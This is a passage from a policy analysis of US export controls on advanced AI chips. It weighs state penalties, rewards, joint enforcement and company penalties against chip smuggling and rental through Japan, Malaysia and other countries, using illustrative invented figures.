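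The Dutch could respond by threatening to halt exports of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the most advanced chips and which no other company makes. They are unlikely to halt them entirely, because ASML makes the machines' light source, a key part, in California, and a halt would ruin its own business first. Slower cooperation is more plausible. For example, Japanese companies supply much of the photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical for printing circuits, that Chinese factories use. Washington needs Tokyo's help to stop any batch that contains nothing American and was made without American technology.

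On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might be postponed to the following year. According to AIAIAI.FYI, negotiators included it in the defence bill text they released the same day.

Japan is also a host state. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese company, Datasection, which had about 15,000 of them at its Osaka site. If those were B200s, their combined TPP was about 540 million, or 45 times the level at which rental now requires a licence. The new rental rule applies in both Osaka and Johor. But it is hard to imagine Washington cutting off Japan's chip supply over Datasection, and if it punished Malaysia for the same conduct, it would look as though it was doing so because Malaysia is less useful to the United States.

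A supporter of penalties could reply that if the threat works on Malaysia and Thailand, fewer chips reach China, even though Japan is safe from penalties. That is true of resale, but the effect on rental depends on whether Chinese customers can switch to renting chips in Osaka.

### Whether the trade would move elsewhere

When Dubai tightened its checks after 2007, some traffickers moved to Malaysian ports. The same could happen with chips:

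net reduction = T × s × (1 − m)

Chips that one government stops may still reach an adversary by another route. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50,000 chips a year reach an adversary through one country, and a penalty leads its government to stop 80 per cent of them. If 70 per cent of the stopped chips go through a neighbouring country instead, 40,000 fewer pass through the penalised country but only 12,000 fewer reach the adversary. American officials who looked only at the penalised country would credit the penalty with more than three times its actual effect.

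Resale can move to another country quickly. An intermediary needs a new company, a bank account and a freight agent, which it can arrange in weeks. The new licence requirement for five countries gives it a reason to look for a country without one, such as the Philippines, and the Commerce Department has to notice the new route before it can extend the list. Shipments of chips to Russia shifted in the same way. Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Should Crack Down on Chinese Chip Suppliers to Russia* (2024) describes a report that found Russia kept developing new import patterns. The report recommended new sanctions on dealers every month or two.

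Rental businesses take longer to relocate, because a new data centre needs land, a power connection and often two years of construction. Operators also can't escape the November rule by moving to another country, although Morrison Foerster suggested that those with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

Pushing smuggling into another country still helps the United States. Smugglers who have to find a new port lose time and pay new people, and each new arrangement is another chance for an informer to come forward. The gain is largest if neighbouring states tighten controls together, because penalising one country at a time sends the business to its neighbours.

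### Rewards, joint enforcement and penalties on companies

The alternatives to penalising states act on different parts of the model.

| Measure | What it changes | Where it works worst |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the state | Creates L, though q may be low | States that Washington needs |
| Reward for agreed steps | Offsets C | States that would have taken the steps anyway |
| Joint enforcement | Lowers C and b, and may raise a | Governments that want the trade to continue |
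| Penalties on companies alone | The company's choice, not the state's | Shell companies |

When a penalty fails because Washington often blames honest governments, a reward can still work. In the table's second row, policing saves the state $0.5 billion and costs it $1 billion. A reward worth more than $0.5 billion would make policing worthwhile, as long as it depended on things the government fully controls, such as collecting data centres' customer lists. A reward that depended on no chip ever leaking would have the same weakness as the penalty.

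The cheapest reward the United States can offer is a licence, because an American company makes money on the sale. That weakens the usual objection to rewards, which is that the United States would be paying countries to do what they should do anyway and that others would then ask for payment. BIS can also grant licences in batches and stop if it no longer receives customer lists, without having to declare anyone at fault. This worked with the Gulf states. It is more awkward in Malaysia, where the licence requirement is new and buyers see a quick approval as getting back something Washington took away.

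Joint enforcement helps most where a government is willing but lacks staff or information. A paper posted by The Republic of Agora (2024) proposes regional units in which a few BIS experts and officers on loan from local customs services would share intelligence and investigate together. Such a unit could also reduce confusion for a foreign customs service, because one smuggling ring may concern three US departments. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains that Commerce controls AI chips, State controls weapons and the Treasury runs financial sanctions.

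Suppose American staff and data cut the cost of policing from $1 billion to $0.8 billion and the chance of wrongly blaming an honest government from 0.4 to 0.2. With the other invented figures unchanged, policing now saves the state $1.5 billion, so the state polices even though the penalty is no heavier.

A government that profits from the trade could join such a unit to learn what Washington knows. The two sides could limit that risk by starting with shipments already under investigation and adding others as trust grew. Washington would also have to offer something in return. A written promise not to penalise a state for violations it uncovers and reports would be a small concession and would directly lower b.

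Penalties on companies alone avoid the question of whether a government is at fault, and they should deter large operators well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an operator earns $100 million from Chinese customers and would lose $1 billion of future business without new chips. BIS can examine its servers and contracts, so assume a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation and a 5 per cent chance of a false finding. Washington loses little by cutting off one company, so let q be 0.8. Obeying the rule then saves the operator an expected $440 million, more than four times the $100 million it gives up.

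Shell companies don't respond to this, because they have no future business to lose. Pressure on the distributors that supply them is more promising. The report that Export Compliance Daily described found that Western chipmakers sold most of the chips Russia was buying to distributors, who passed them through further layers of dealers. It argued that penalties would make distributors check their buyers. The November rule already requires exporters and data centres to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership among their customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Republic of Agora paper goes further and would let only screened sellers and freight companies handle the chips. This would put smugglers operating under a new name at a disadvantage, but also honest start-ups.

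The main argument against relying on companies alone is that BIS may be unable to gather evidence without help from local police. BIS can partly solve this by requiring each operator to prove where its chips are before it buys more. That fails when the government owns the operator or tells it not to let inspectors in. BIS can refuse that operator's next order, but a ministry could have another state company place it, and BIS could then withhold the chips only by refusing sales to the whole country.
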